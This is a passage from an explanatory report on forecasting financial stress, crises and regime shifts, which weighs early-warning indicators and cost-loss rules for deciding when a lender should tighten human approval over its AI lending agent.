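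Aldasoro and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, forecast stress further ahead in the US markets for government bonds, short-term loans and foreign exchange. They estimated the level that stress should exceed only one time in ten, and penalised a forecast that was too low nine times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount. Three months ahead, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored up to 27 percent better in foreign exchange than a model using only past stress. It also did better for short-term loans from two months ahead, but not significantly better for government bonds. The current level of stress was still among the random forest's best predictors.

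More inputs did not always improve forecasts. A conventional model with 44 predictors fitted past data better than the simple model but forecast new data worse.

A second team at the same bank, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025), forecast disruption in the euro-yen market in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*. They trained a neural network on data up to 2020 to predict average conditions over a 20-day period that began 60 business days later. In tests between 2021 and 2024, its errors were larger than those of a model that mostly repeated the current value, including around ten known episodes of stress. Its forecasts still followed the rises and falls of the real series, and it signalled rising risk before the banking turmoil of March 2023. But it essentially missed the onset of Covid-19, even though that period was in its training data. Aquilina and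 colleagues attribute this miss to a cause completely outside the financial system.

Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, looked for early warnings in traders' behavior instead of prices. Using order records from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, they found participants whose trading became more erratic before volatility jumped, in some cases one to five days ahead. However, the test covered only five turbulent days, and the team chose the participants for each day using the other four, some of which came later. The signal did not clearly rise before the two days in March 2020, and the signal before a day in January may have reflected traders preparing for a scheduled settlement date.

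A few days' warning would be enough to switch on an approval rule if the officers were already in place, but far too short for the lender whose offers stay open for 30 days. The three-month forecasts would give that lender enough time, but how much they improve on simple models varies by market.

### A turbulent month or a new regime

Even an accurate forecast of stress would not necessarily forecast a regime shift. GARCH treats turbulence as a temporary departure from a fixed normal level. Suppose the true variance doubles permanently, from 1 to 2. With the same settings as before, the model's forecast for the next day climbs to about 1.8 and stays there, but its forecast for a year ahead remains close to 1 because it keeps predicting a return to the old level. The error lasts until analysts re-estimate the model with enough data from the new period. Danielsson and colleagues avoided GARCH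 partly because volatility in their long records seemed to have had several normal levels.

The relations that a lending agent relies on can also change without a matching change in the stock market. The crash of October 1987 was one of the worst in history, yet the next US recession did not begin until 1990. The link between unemployment and car loan defaults weakened after 2020 and stayed weak long after the market panic of March 2020 had passed. When Upstart's borrowers began to do worse than expected in mid-2021, US share prices were still rising towards the record they reached in January 2022.

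## How well have financial crises been predicted?

In a financial crisis, many banks fail or nearly fail at once and cut their lending, which usually deepens the downturn. Economists who try to forecast these crises mostly look at debt, because share prices and volatility are a poor guide to when borrowers will stop paying. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictable Financial Crises* that rapid growth in debt and asset prices gives warning years ahead. They quote an opposing view from the former US Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner, who wrote that crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted".

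### From alarm levels to long credit records

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) used an early method that set a separate alarm level for each monthly economic indicator, such as exports or foreign reserves. An alarm counted as correct if a currency crisis followed within 24 months. The level chosen for each indicator was the one with the lowest ratio of noise to signal, which is the share of calm months with an alarm divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. If an alarm sounds in 10 percent of calm months and 40 percent of pre-crisis months, the ratio is 0.25. A stricter level that sets off the alarm in 1 percent of calm months and 5 percent of pre-crisis months has a better ratio, 0.20, but misses 95 percent of pre-crisis months.

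Claudio Borio and his co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements focused on credit. Borio and Lowe (2002) found that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. The group's best-known indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and the slow-moving trend in that ratio. If debt is 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. Regulators later tied bank capital buffers to the gap. One weakness is that a long boom pulls up the trend, so the gap can narrow while debt is still growing fast.

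Those three decades contain few crises in rich countries, so Schularick and Taylor (2012) used data going back to 1870. They found that credit growth also predicted crises over this longer period, but only modestly. When yearly credit growth was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crisis within five years was 2.8 percentage points higher. Greenwood and colleagues got almost the same figure from their postwar data.

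It is unclear how much machine learning can improve forecasts. *Does machine learning help us predict banking crises?* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) found that machine learning methods fitted past crises better than a conventional statistical model but forecast later ones worse. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein and colleagues, 2023) reported more success, using records going back to 1870. However, its main test set aside episodes at random for evaluation, so a model could learn from crises that came after the ones it had to predict.

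### When debt and prices boom together

Greenwood and colleagues improved on predictions from credit growth with a simpler method. They looked for years in which debt and asset prices had both grown fast, using annual data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. Their list of crises includes episodes in which bank shares fell by more than 30 percent and many banks failed, and episodes in which creditors panicked and withdrew short-term funding. A crisis began in about 4 percent of country-years (one country in one year).

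A country is in the business "red zone" if, over the past three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP and share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent after inflation. Increases above these limits are in the top fifth of all country-years for business debt and the top third for share prices. The household red zone uses the same rankings for household debt and house prices, with limits of 7.6 percentage points of GDP and about 14 percent.

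The table shows the share of country-years that were followed by a crisis. In the middling years, debt growth was in the middle fifth and price growth in the middle third.

| Crisis begins within | Business red zone | Middling years, business | Household red zone | Middling years, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 years | 26.7% | 6.8% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 years | 45.3% | 8.0% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
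| 4 years | 48.0% | 10.2% | 41.2% | 6.7% |

Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a financial crisis within three years at about 40 percent after a joint boom in debt and prices, compared with about 7 percent in normal times, when neither has grown unusually fast.

A crisis followed within three years in 15 of the 19 country-years when businesses and households were both in the red zone. Several of these are successive years of one boom, such as Spain's from 2005 to 2007, so the 19 cases are not independent. Only seven crises followed years when both were in the red zone.

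### A higher risk without a date

In the business column, the chance that a crisis begins is about 13 percent in the first year, another 13 percent in the second and another 19 percent in the third. A forecaster who sees the red zone can therefore say that the next three years are dangerous, but has little reason to pick one of them.

The lender in the first section needs a little over 32 days to restrict its agent. If a crisis is equally likely to begin on any day of the first year, the chance that it begins in the next 32 days is about 1.2 percent in the business red zone, more than three times the roughly 0.35 percent in an average country-year. A lender in the red zone that expects no crisis in those 32 days will still be right almost 99 times out of 100.

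The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A lender that tightened its agent's autonomy at the first signal would have paid for extra credit officers for about five years before the crisis. Under the three-year rule, the signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms, although the boom ended in a crisis.

Of the 50 crises in the data, 32 followed a red zone in at least one sector within three years. But 109 of the 170 country-years in a red zone had no crisis in the next three years. Greenwood and colleagues also tried a looser "yellow zone", with debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. Yellow-zone signals preceded 41 of the 50 crises, but only one in five signals was followed by a crisis, and the first signal came 6.3 years before the crisis on average. Seven of the other nine crises came soon after an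 earlier crisis, when debt and prices had had little time to boom again.

There is strong evidence that joint booms raise the risk of a crisis, but only weak evidence about when a crisis will occur. Whether a 40 percent risk justifies a restriction depends on how much harm false alarms and missed crises do.

### Why single banks are easier to predict

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) notes that studies using credit and asset prices to predict whole-system crises typically report an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75. These scores are in-sample, meaning researchers tested each model on the data they used to build it. Greenwood and colleagues did slightly better, with 0.74 to 0.77.

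Correia and colleagues predicted the failure of individual US banks. They collected the accounts of about 37,000 banks, more than 5,000 of which failed. Their historical sample covers national banks from 1863 to 1934, before federal deposit insurance was fully in place, and their modern sample covers commercial banks from 1959 to 2024.

The main predictors of bank failure are signs of weak solvency and reliance on expensive funding. In the modern sample, the measure of solvency is net income relative to assets, and the measure of expensive funding is the share of time deposits and wholesale borrowing. The predictors also include the interaction between the two, because a bank with both problems is especially likely to fail. The full model adds the bank's age, its growth over the past three years, and national economic growth and inflation.

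The out-of-sample test forecasts each year using only earlier data, after ten years of training. The table gives the full model's AUC.

| Failure within | 1863–1934, in-sample | 1863–1934, out-of-sample | 1959–2024, in-sample | 1959–2024, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 years | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 5 years | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Some out-of-sample scores are higher than the in-sample ones, probably because that test leaves out the ten training years.

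Banks usually weaken slowly. In the modern sample, the share of bad loans at failing banks rose by ten percentage points over the five years before failure. Researchers also have thousands of failures to learn from, compared with 50 crises. In addition, supervisors now largely decide when a bank closes, and if they delay, the problem has longer to show up in its accounts.

Most of a model's alarms can be false even when its AUC is 0.95. If a supervisor accepts false alarms for 10 percent of the banks that survive, the modern model catches 92 percent of the banks that fail within a year. But only 0.34 percent of banks fail in a year. Among 100,000 banks, the model would flag about 313 of the 340 that fail and almost 10,000 that survive, so only about 3 percent of its alarms would be right.

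Much of the AUC probably comes from identifying weak banks rather than predicting when a crisis will come, because it is about as high within major banking crises as over the whole period. To test the timing, Correia and colleagues compared the average predicted risk across all banks with the actual failure rate in the next year. The forecasts explained 40 percent of the variation in the failure rate over the full period and 81 percent since 1970, but they were too low during the Great Depression.

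The 81 percent is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems. Bank failures after the 2008 crisis peaked in 2010, after the US recession had ended. A correct forecast of that peak would have come too late for a lender wanting to restrict its AI agent before borrowers lost their jobs.

### What the indicators missed in 2008

The 2008 crisis hit many countries at almost the same time, so researchers could study where it did the most damage without having to explain its timing. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) compared 107 countries, using changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings during 2008 to estimate how badly each one suffered. It then looked for links between the severity of the crisis in each country and more than 60 possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier, including credit growth, house prices, bank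 capital and the quality of regulation.

Only the earlier rise in share prices reliably predicted how severe the crisis would be. Rose and Spiegel thought this was a bad sign for early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will come. Their update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), tried other measures of severity and other groups of countries. It again found few reliable indicators, although richer countries seemed to suffer more and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected.

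One reply is that crises can spread from one country to another. Rose and Spiegel left out links between countries and acknowledged that this could explain their result. Greenwood and colleagues accounted for global conditions by adding the share of countries in each red zone each year. In 2007, Germany was nowhere near either red zone, but about a third of the sample countries were in each. With those shares included, the estimated chance of a German crisis within three years was 37 percent, and one began in 2008.

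The two teams also asked different questions. Rose and Spiegel tried to explain how much damage one crisis did in each country, while Greenwood and colleagues used many crises over six decades to estimate whether one would begin. A boom can raise the chance of a crisis even if the size of the boom does little to predict the damage. But the damage also matters to lenders, because a mild crisis may barely change how their customers repay.

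Another objection is that Greenwood and colleagues designed their indicator after 2008, with the benefit of hindsight. To check this, they repeated the analysis with data up to 2000. The business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger, though the results were somewhat weaker when they also used pre-2000 data to set the thresholds for a boom. They also tested thresholds set each year using only data up to that year. The three-year risk of a crisis was then 34 percentage points higher in the business red zone, instead of 38, and 24 points higher in the household red zone, instead of 30. An economist working before 2008 could therefore have found much of the pattern.

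Researchers can't do much about the small number of crises. Even 50 crises provide less evidence than 50 independent events would, because many of them began together in 2007 and 2008. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this overlap, which cut the ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error from 5.6 to 3.1 in one business forecast. That is still statistically significant. The household red zone had no clear predictive value in developing countries, but they had only 106 country-years of data there.

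The rarity of crises also limits standard models that give each country its own baseline risk. These models cannot estimate a baseline for a country that has never had a crisis, so they have to drop it. Pigini, Pionati and Valentini (2025), in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models*, instead sort similar countries into groups that share a baseline. This keeps all the data and makes it possible to forecast a country's first crisis, but the data still contain few crises.

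Historians also disagree about which events count as crises and when they began. Greenwood and colleagues use a list in which crises began in the United Kingdom in 1973, 1991 and 2008. A second list dates them to 1974, 1991 and 2007, and a third adds crises in 1984 and 1995. The main results were broadly similar with all three lists, so the red zone does not depend on one team's judgement. But a one-year disagreement about start dates is large when measuring lead time.

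Forecasters also have to work with early figures for debt and GDP, which statisticians may later revise. Greenwood and colleagues point out that their indicator uses familiar series that are available in real time, but they tested it on databases that others compiled later. Their tests with earlier limits exclude data from later years, but not later corrections to earlier figures. As with Upstart's monthly index, a small correction could move a country back below the alarm level.

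### A current warning about AI finance

The boom in AI investment has prompted warnings that can't yet be checked against an outcome. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes stretched share prices for AI companies, rapid growth in their borrowing, and more use of borrowed money to buy shares. The Bank also judged that UK household and company debt was low by historical standards. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned on 1 October that the AI boom could bring market shocks.

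The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

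These bonds alone would not put the United States in the business red zone. They amount to about 1 percent of US GDP, while the red zone requires business debt to rise by about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years. Other borrowing could make up the difference. Companies also finance some of the investment through separate entities, leases and guarantees, so an indicator based on ordinary debt figures may miss part of the risk.

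The Bank explains how trouble could start and spread. Investors might lower their expectations of AI revenues, for example, and losses on shares could force indebted funds to sell government bonds. But it does not say when this might happen.

The Bank of England had already warned about stretched AI valuations in December 2025, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. A lender that tightened its agent's limits then would have kept them tight for almost a year while the UK financial system remained resilient. Waiting for the November report would have delayed the tightening until the week after companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, as Morningstar reports.

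## When is an unreliable warning worth acting on?

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the precaution is cheap and a missed shift is expensive. Weather forecasters have long compared the two with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, explains it for a user who can pay a cost C for protection. An unprotected user loses L if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the probability of the event is p, going without protection costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection when:

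**p × L > C**, or equally, **p > C/L**

For the lender, C is the cost of restricting its agent for a month, including officers' pay and the business lost while customers wait. If a downturn begins that month, L is the loss the lender avoids by having already restricted the agent instead of waiting to detect the downturn. Suppose a downturn would cost the lender $2 million with no restriction, $1.6 million with a reactive one and $600,000 with an anticipatory one. L is then $1 million, the difference between the last two figures. The sooner the lender can detect a downturn that has begun, the smaller L becomes.

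If having officers approve the 200 largest changes each day costs $30,000 a month, the cost-to-loss ratio (C/L) is 3 percent. The lender should require these approvals whenever the chance of a downturn beginning that month is higher than 3 percent.

### An alarm that is wrong 12 times out of 13

Suppose one shift occurs per 100 months, and an alarm catches 80 percent of shifts but also sounds in 10 percent of quiet months. Over 10,000 months, the alarm sounds for 80 of the 100 shifts and in 990 of the 9,900 quiet months, so a shift follows 80 of 1,070 alarms, or about 7.5 percent. Restricting the agent for that month is worthwhile only if it costs less than 7.5 percent of the loss prevented. For the lender, that limit is about $75,000, so the $30,000 restriction is worthwhile.

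The alarm is silent in 8,930 months, and a shift occurs in 20 of them, or 0.22 percent. If the restriction costs less than about $2,200, which is 0.22 percent of the loss it prevents, the lender should keep it in force even when the alarm is silent. Stephenson (2025) derives general formulas for both limits in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. The table shows each policy's average monthly cost to the lender, including losses that earlier action would have prevented.

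| Monthly cost of the restriction | Restrict only after a shift | Restrict when the alarm sounds | Restrict always |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,107 | $1,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $3,070 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $5,210 | $30,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $12,700 | $100,000 |

A forecast is worth having only in the two middle rows. At $1,000, a standing restriction is cheapest, and at $100,000, the lender does best to wait for the shift and then react. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes the extreme case, in which an action has benefits and no costs. Such an action makes sense with or without a warning.

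Richardson shows that a yes-or-no alarm is most valuable when C/L equals the frequency of the event, here 1 percent. The share of shifts the alarm catches minus its false alarm rate is 70 percent, so at that ratio it achieves 70 percent of the saving of a perfect forecast.

Forecasts that give a probability are useful over a wider range of cost-loss ratios (C/L) than yes-or-no forecasts, because each user can choose the probability at which to act. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), yes-or-no forecasts of unusual warmth one day ahead had value for users with a C/L between 0.06 and 0.56. Probability forecasts widened that range to between 0.01 and 0.71. Forecasts are still of little use for precautions that cost very little relative to the loss. The AI models in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*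 (2026) provided little or no value for rain and wind when C/L was below 0.01.

Many precautions cost little compared with the losses they guard against. Richardson cites estimated cost-to-loss ratios (C/L) of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. This report has no comparable figures for lending agents, so a lender would have to estimate its own.

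### A high risk spread over three years

Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of a financial crisis within three years at about 40 percent after a joint boom in debt and asset prices. This warning justifies far less spending per month than an alarm that is right 7.5 percent of the time, because a lender that restricts its agent for all 36 months pays for every month but prevents the loss at most once. The restriction is worthwhile only if each month costs less than about 1.1 percent (40/36) of the loss prevented. In normal times, when the three-year risk is about 7 percent, the limit is about 0.2 percent.

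For the imaginary lender, these limits are about $11,000 and $1,900 a month. Having officers approve the largest changes would cost $1.08 million over the three years and save an expected $400,000. The limit is a little higher if the lender stops counting the cost once a crisis begins, because it would have restricted the agent by then anyway. If the crisis is equally likely to begin at any time in the three years, the limit rises from 1.1 to about 1.4 percent.

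The slow signal is more useful when combined with a faster one. Suppose the lender also has the monthly alarm from the first example, and the alarm is equally accurate in booms and in normal times. After a boom, the monthly risk is about 1.1 percent before the alarm sounds and 8.2 percent afterwards. In normal times, it is 0.2 percent before the alarm and 1.5 percent afterwards. The $30,000 restriction is worth imposing only if the risk is at least 3 percent, so the lender should act on the alarm after a boom and ignore it in normal times.

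This arithmetic is possible only if the warning has a time limit. *From trends to optimized forecasts* argues that a forecast of a shift with no date can't be tested, because it can never be shown to be wrong. A fixed period makes the forecast testable and lets users compare the consequences of acting and not acting. It also limits how far forecasters have to extrapolate a trend.

### What the lender has to know first

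*From trends to optimized forecasts* lists three conditions for this kind of decision. Decision-makers must have some knowledge of the possible futures (H1D), know what actions are open to them (H2D), and be able to estimate with some confidence what they would gain and lose by acting or not acting (H3D). All three conditions are more likely to hold for the near future, so warnings over longer periods call for more caution.

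The lender meets H2D fairly well because it can list the ways to restrict its agent. H1D is harder to meet because the next downturn may not resemble any in the lender's records. For H3D, the lender can estimate officers' pay and lost business, but the loss prevented depends on how badly the agent would have performed in conditions it has never encountered. A false alarm also harms customers who are refused credit because of it, and that harm may not appear in the lender's accounts.

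The probability that an alarm is right is also uncertain. If shifts occur once in 200 months instead of once in 100, only 3.9 percent of the alarms in the first example are right. The share is the same if the original shift rate is correct but the false alarm rate is 20 percent instead of 10. The $30,000 restriction is still worth imposing under either error alone, but not under both, because only 2 percent of alarms are then right. Errors of this size are likely when an alarm's track record comes from a handful of past shifts or, as Ashwin and colleagues warn, from settings that analysts chose in hindsight.

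The rule also assumes that the restriction is in force before the shift, so a lender that needs 32 days to tighten its agent's autonomy can't use an alarm about the current month. Earlier warnings are usually less reliable. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of weather-related power cuts, the highest value a utility could get from forecasts made one day ahead was 0.377 of a perfect forecast's value, and this fell to 0.302 for forecasts made five days ahead.

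Stephenson's version also assumes that events occur at a constant rate and independently of one another, although financial crises come in clusters. The basic rule uses only average costs, which suits a large bank better than a lender that one bad downturn could bankrupt.

### How easily should the alarm sound?

Analysts can make an alarm more sensitive, which catches more events but gives more false alarms. The best setting depends on what the user wants to avoid. Stephenson works through an example with a moderately good forecasting system and a hazard, such as frost, that occurs on one day in 30. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The table shows the average loss over 30 days as a multiple of the loss from one unprotected event.

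| Setting | Events caught | Quiet days with an alarm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Lowest average loss | 48% | 8% | 0.81 |
| Lowest risk of a very large loss | 75% | 23% | 0.99 |
| Nearest to a perfect forecast | 76% | 24% | 1.01 |
| Always act | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |

The alarm setting with the lowest average loss misses more than half of the events. A user who mainly fears a very large total loss should accept almost three times as many false alarms, even though the average loss is then barely lower than with no alarm. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning systems*, likewise conclude that the best design depends on the possible damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

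The fourth row shows what can go wrong when analysts choose a setting without considering costs. *From trends to optimized forecasts* describes a common definition of the best setting, the one that comes closest to catching every shift with no false alarms. It adds that users can weight missed shifts and false alarms by their cost. In Stephenson's example, a user who skips this weighting does slightly worse than one who never acts.

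Measures of skill have a similar limitation. *From trends to optimized forecasts* cautions that the AUC can give a false impression when one outcome is much more common than the other. It discusses an alternative called informedness, which is the share of shifts caught minus the false alarm rate. The monthly alarm has an informedness of 0.7, but it would have the same score if shifts occurred once in 1,000 months and only 0.8 percent of alarms were right. For a forecast that states a probability, the Brier score gives a fuller picture. It averages the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a shift, 0 for no shift), so it penalises exaggerated probabilities even when the forecast is good at ranking periods by risk.

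Real alarms show the same trade-off. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (Yi and Seo, 2026) studied 2,427 cases of ice forming on South Korean expressways. Trends in variance and autocorrelation predicted icing no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, probably because the weather forces the change from outside. A model using temperature, humidity and recent cooling did much better. Forecasting six hours ahead, it caught 80 percent of cases, with 3.57 false alarms per station per day. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 2.14 but caught 70 percent of cases, and requiring two alarms in a row reduced them to 1.47 but caught 55 percent.

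Better information helped more than a stricter setting. When Yi and Seo added weather data from the surrounding area, the model still caught 80 percent of cases but gave only 1.17 false alarms per station per day. The typical warning time fell from 246 minutes to 203. A lender may likewise gain more from finding a second source of evidence than from adjusting the alarm level on the first.

### Alarm fatigue and false reassurance

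The lender in the first example would get a false alarm about every ten months and a correct one about every ten years, so few members of its risk committee would ever see a correct one. If the committee came to ignore half of the alarms at random, the lender's average monthly saving with the $30,000 restriction would halve, from $4,790 to about $2,400.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, study this problem using Aesop's fable. They estimate that running to the flock costs the villagers $60 in lost work, while a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as 90 percent of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

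Roulston and Smith then assume that people are more likely to act on a warning when a higher probability is required to issue it. In their simplest version, the share of people who act equals the required probability, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. Even if protection costs almost nothing, the best policy is to warn only when the probability is above about 58 percent. A lower threshold would produce more warnings, but too few people would act on them.

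This argument for stricter alarms is weaker when shifts are rare. Roulston and Smith find that when high probabilities seldom occur and users are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold reduces average costs by less than 5 percent, because users respond only to near-certain forecasts and there are hardly any. The lender might do better to rely less on the committee's patience, for example by having the restriction take effect automatically unless the committee votes against it. Members would still vote against it if they no longer believed the alarm, so they need to know beforehand that most alarms will be false and why the lender acts on them anyway.

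Vague warnings can also fail to make a group cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty and early warning signals* reports an experiment in which players had to cooperate to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold whose position was uncertain. A warning that located the threshold to within 10 percent of its value increased cooperation, but not reliably enough to prevent catastrophe. A warning that located it to within 30 percent did not help.

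The opposite danger is that people take too much comfort when no warning comes. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues (2025), in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, model a manager who exploits a system, such as a fishery, with an unknown threshold. Having a warning system makes the manager more cautious at first. If no warning comes, the manager concludes that the threshold is probably still far away and takes more risk. The overall chance of crossing the threshold can then be higher than with no warning system.

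This can still be a sensible choice, because the manager also catches more fish. The University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* reports that the alarm level that adds the most economic value differs from the one that reduces risk the most, and that a good choice lies between them. In the model, the manager's own actions cause the shift, whereas one lender's decisions barely affect the economy. But a lender can also increase its exposure while the alarm is silent. The alarm in the first example misses a fifth of shifts, so a lender with five times the exposure in silent months would expect to lose as much from missed shifts as it would from all shifts without the alarm.

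### Several small restrictions instead of one

A lender can choose steps between full autonomy and full review. Because the rule compares probability with C/L, the lender can take cheap steps on weak evidence and save expensive ones for strong evidence. It should judge each step by the extra cost and the extra loss prevented. The figures below are again invented, but the staffing figures are calculated from the ten minutes an officer needs to check a change.

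| Step | Extra cost per month | Extra loss prevented | Pays if the monthly risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten offers from 30 days to five | $400 | $200,000 | 0.2% |
| Officers approve the 200 largest changes a day | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | 3% |
| Officers approve all 5,000 changes a day | $700,000 | $300,000 | never |

The risk is 0.22 percent when the monthly alarm is silent and 7.5 percent when it sounds. The lender should therefore keep offers short at all times, but have officers approve the largest changes only when the alarm sounds. It should not pay for full review even if a downturn is certain, because the extra officers would cost more than they save.

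Some early steps are worthwhile mainly because they make later ones possible. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* describes coastal plans in which agreed signals trigger near-term action while keeping long-term options open. The Dutch Delta Programme, for example, monitors both sea-level projections and how often storm surge barriers close. A lender could train extra officers after a boom in debt and prices, when the risk is higher but its timing is unknown, and give them approval duties only when a faster indicator signals trouble. With the officers already trained, the lender could act on shorter warnings.

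### When prevention hides the evidence

Lake managers who stop an algal bloom after a warning can't easily show that the warning was right, because their records contain an alarm and no bloom, as they would after a false alarm. Suppose managers with an alarm like the one in the first example prevent half of the 80 shifts it catches in 10,000 months. The record then contains 60 shifts, 40 of them with an alarm, and 1,030 alarms with no shift. The alarm appears to catch 67 percent of shifts instead of 80 percent, and 3.7 percent of alarms appear to be right instead of 7.5 percent. If acting on an alarm costs 5 percent of the average loss it prevents when a shift is coming, the alarm is worth acting on, but someone relying on this record would abandon it.

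The lender has an easier problem, because restricting its agent does not stop a recession. *From trends to optimized forecasts* calls this adaptation, as opposed to mitigation, which tries to prevent the shift. The lender will find out whether the downturn came, but not how much money the restriction saved, because it never sees what would have happened if officers had approved the limits they refused. It could estimate the savings by letting the agent keep its former autonomy for a small random group of customers and comparing its losses on them with its losses on other customers. The experiment would cost money in a downturn, but it would let the lender measure L instead of guessing it.

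Responding to a false alarm can also make it look correct. *From trends to optimized forecasts* notes that in financial systems, knowledge of a coming shift can have effects long before the shift itself. If many lenders restricted their agents on the same alarm, households would have less credit and might cut their spending. This could cause a downturn that would not otherwise have happened, and the lenders would record the alarm as a success.

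## What happened when restrictions were imposed before a shift?

Lake managers who prevent an algal bloom can show that the warning was right if a similar lake nearby is left unprotected. Michael Pace of the University of Virginia and his colleagues set up this comparison in the summer of 2015 at Peter Lake, where several of them had earlier run the bass experiment. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of acting on early-warning signals.

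### Stopping a bloom in Peter Lake

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes an experiment in which a team gradually added nutrients to Peter Lake to provoke a bloom. The team planned to stop adding them when the warning signals crossed preset limits. Of the two comparison lakes, one received no nutrients and the other received them throughout.

In the public lecture *Early Warnings of Big Changes in Ecosystems*, Carpenter (2016) explains how the alarm worked. Every day, a computer recalculated the variance and autocorrelation of the sensor readings. It then applied quickest detection, a Cold War statistical method for spotting incoming missiles, and texted the researchers if an alarm sounded. The stopping rule required alarms in both chlorophyll and phycocyanin, a pigment specific to blue-green algae. The researchers had programmed this rule months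 earlier so that they could not bend it.

Most of the alarms came from about 9 June onwards, and the full set had been triggered by 25 June. The team stopped adding nutrients on 29 June. Pigment levels began to fall the next day, and the lake came to resemble the one without added nutrients, while a large bloom developed in the lake that was still receiving them. Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai, 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*). In 2014, the team had kept fertilising Peter Lake after the alarms, and a large bloom followed 20 to 40 days later.

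This is good evidence that stopping the nutrients prevented a bloom, but weaker evidence that the alarm was necessary. Peter Lake was already turning green on 29 June and its pigment levels had been climbing quickly, so a simple limit on pigment might have led to the same decision. The team also had no comparison lake where it stopped the nutrients two weeks later. If algae in these lakes simply increase and decrease with the supply of nutrients, a later stop would have worked too, and there may have been no threshold to avoid.

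The experiment covers one lake in one summer, and the signals were less clear elsewhere. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the 2014 experiment, autocorrelation also rose in a second fertilised lake, but no bloom of blue-green algae followed. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) adds that weak blooms set off few alarms, and that the method depended heavily on prior knowledge, models and comparison lakes. The four days between the last alarm and the decision to stop would sometimes have been too long, because the shortest warning Wilkinson and colleagues report was one day.

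The researchers fully controlled the cause of the bloom and could remove it in a day at almost no cost, which few lake managers can do. Carpenter points out that 40,000 cows live around Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and that summer storms wash a winter's worth of manure into the water. A warning in June would come after the manure was on the fields. Samarrai reports that the system is useful only where managers can cut nutrients quickly or treat the algae.

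Pace and Carpenter both say it would be better to keep nutrients low in the first place, which would be a standing restriction. Bank regulators have also moved toward standing restrictions, after a decade of trying to time restrictions in advance.

### A bank buffer for credit booms

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. In 2010, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced an extra capital requirement called the countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators raise the buffer during a credit boom, because such booms make a crisis more likely, and cut it in a downturn so that banks can keep lending. The buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. If it is set at 2 percent, a bank with $100 billion of these assets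 needs $2 billion of extra capital.

The buffer was therefore an anticipatory restriction, and it was slow to impose. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020), banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, whereas a cut applies immediately. Before giving notice, regulators also need time to recognise a boom and agree on a response.

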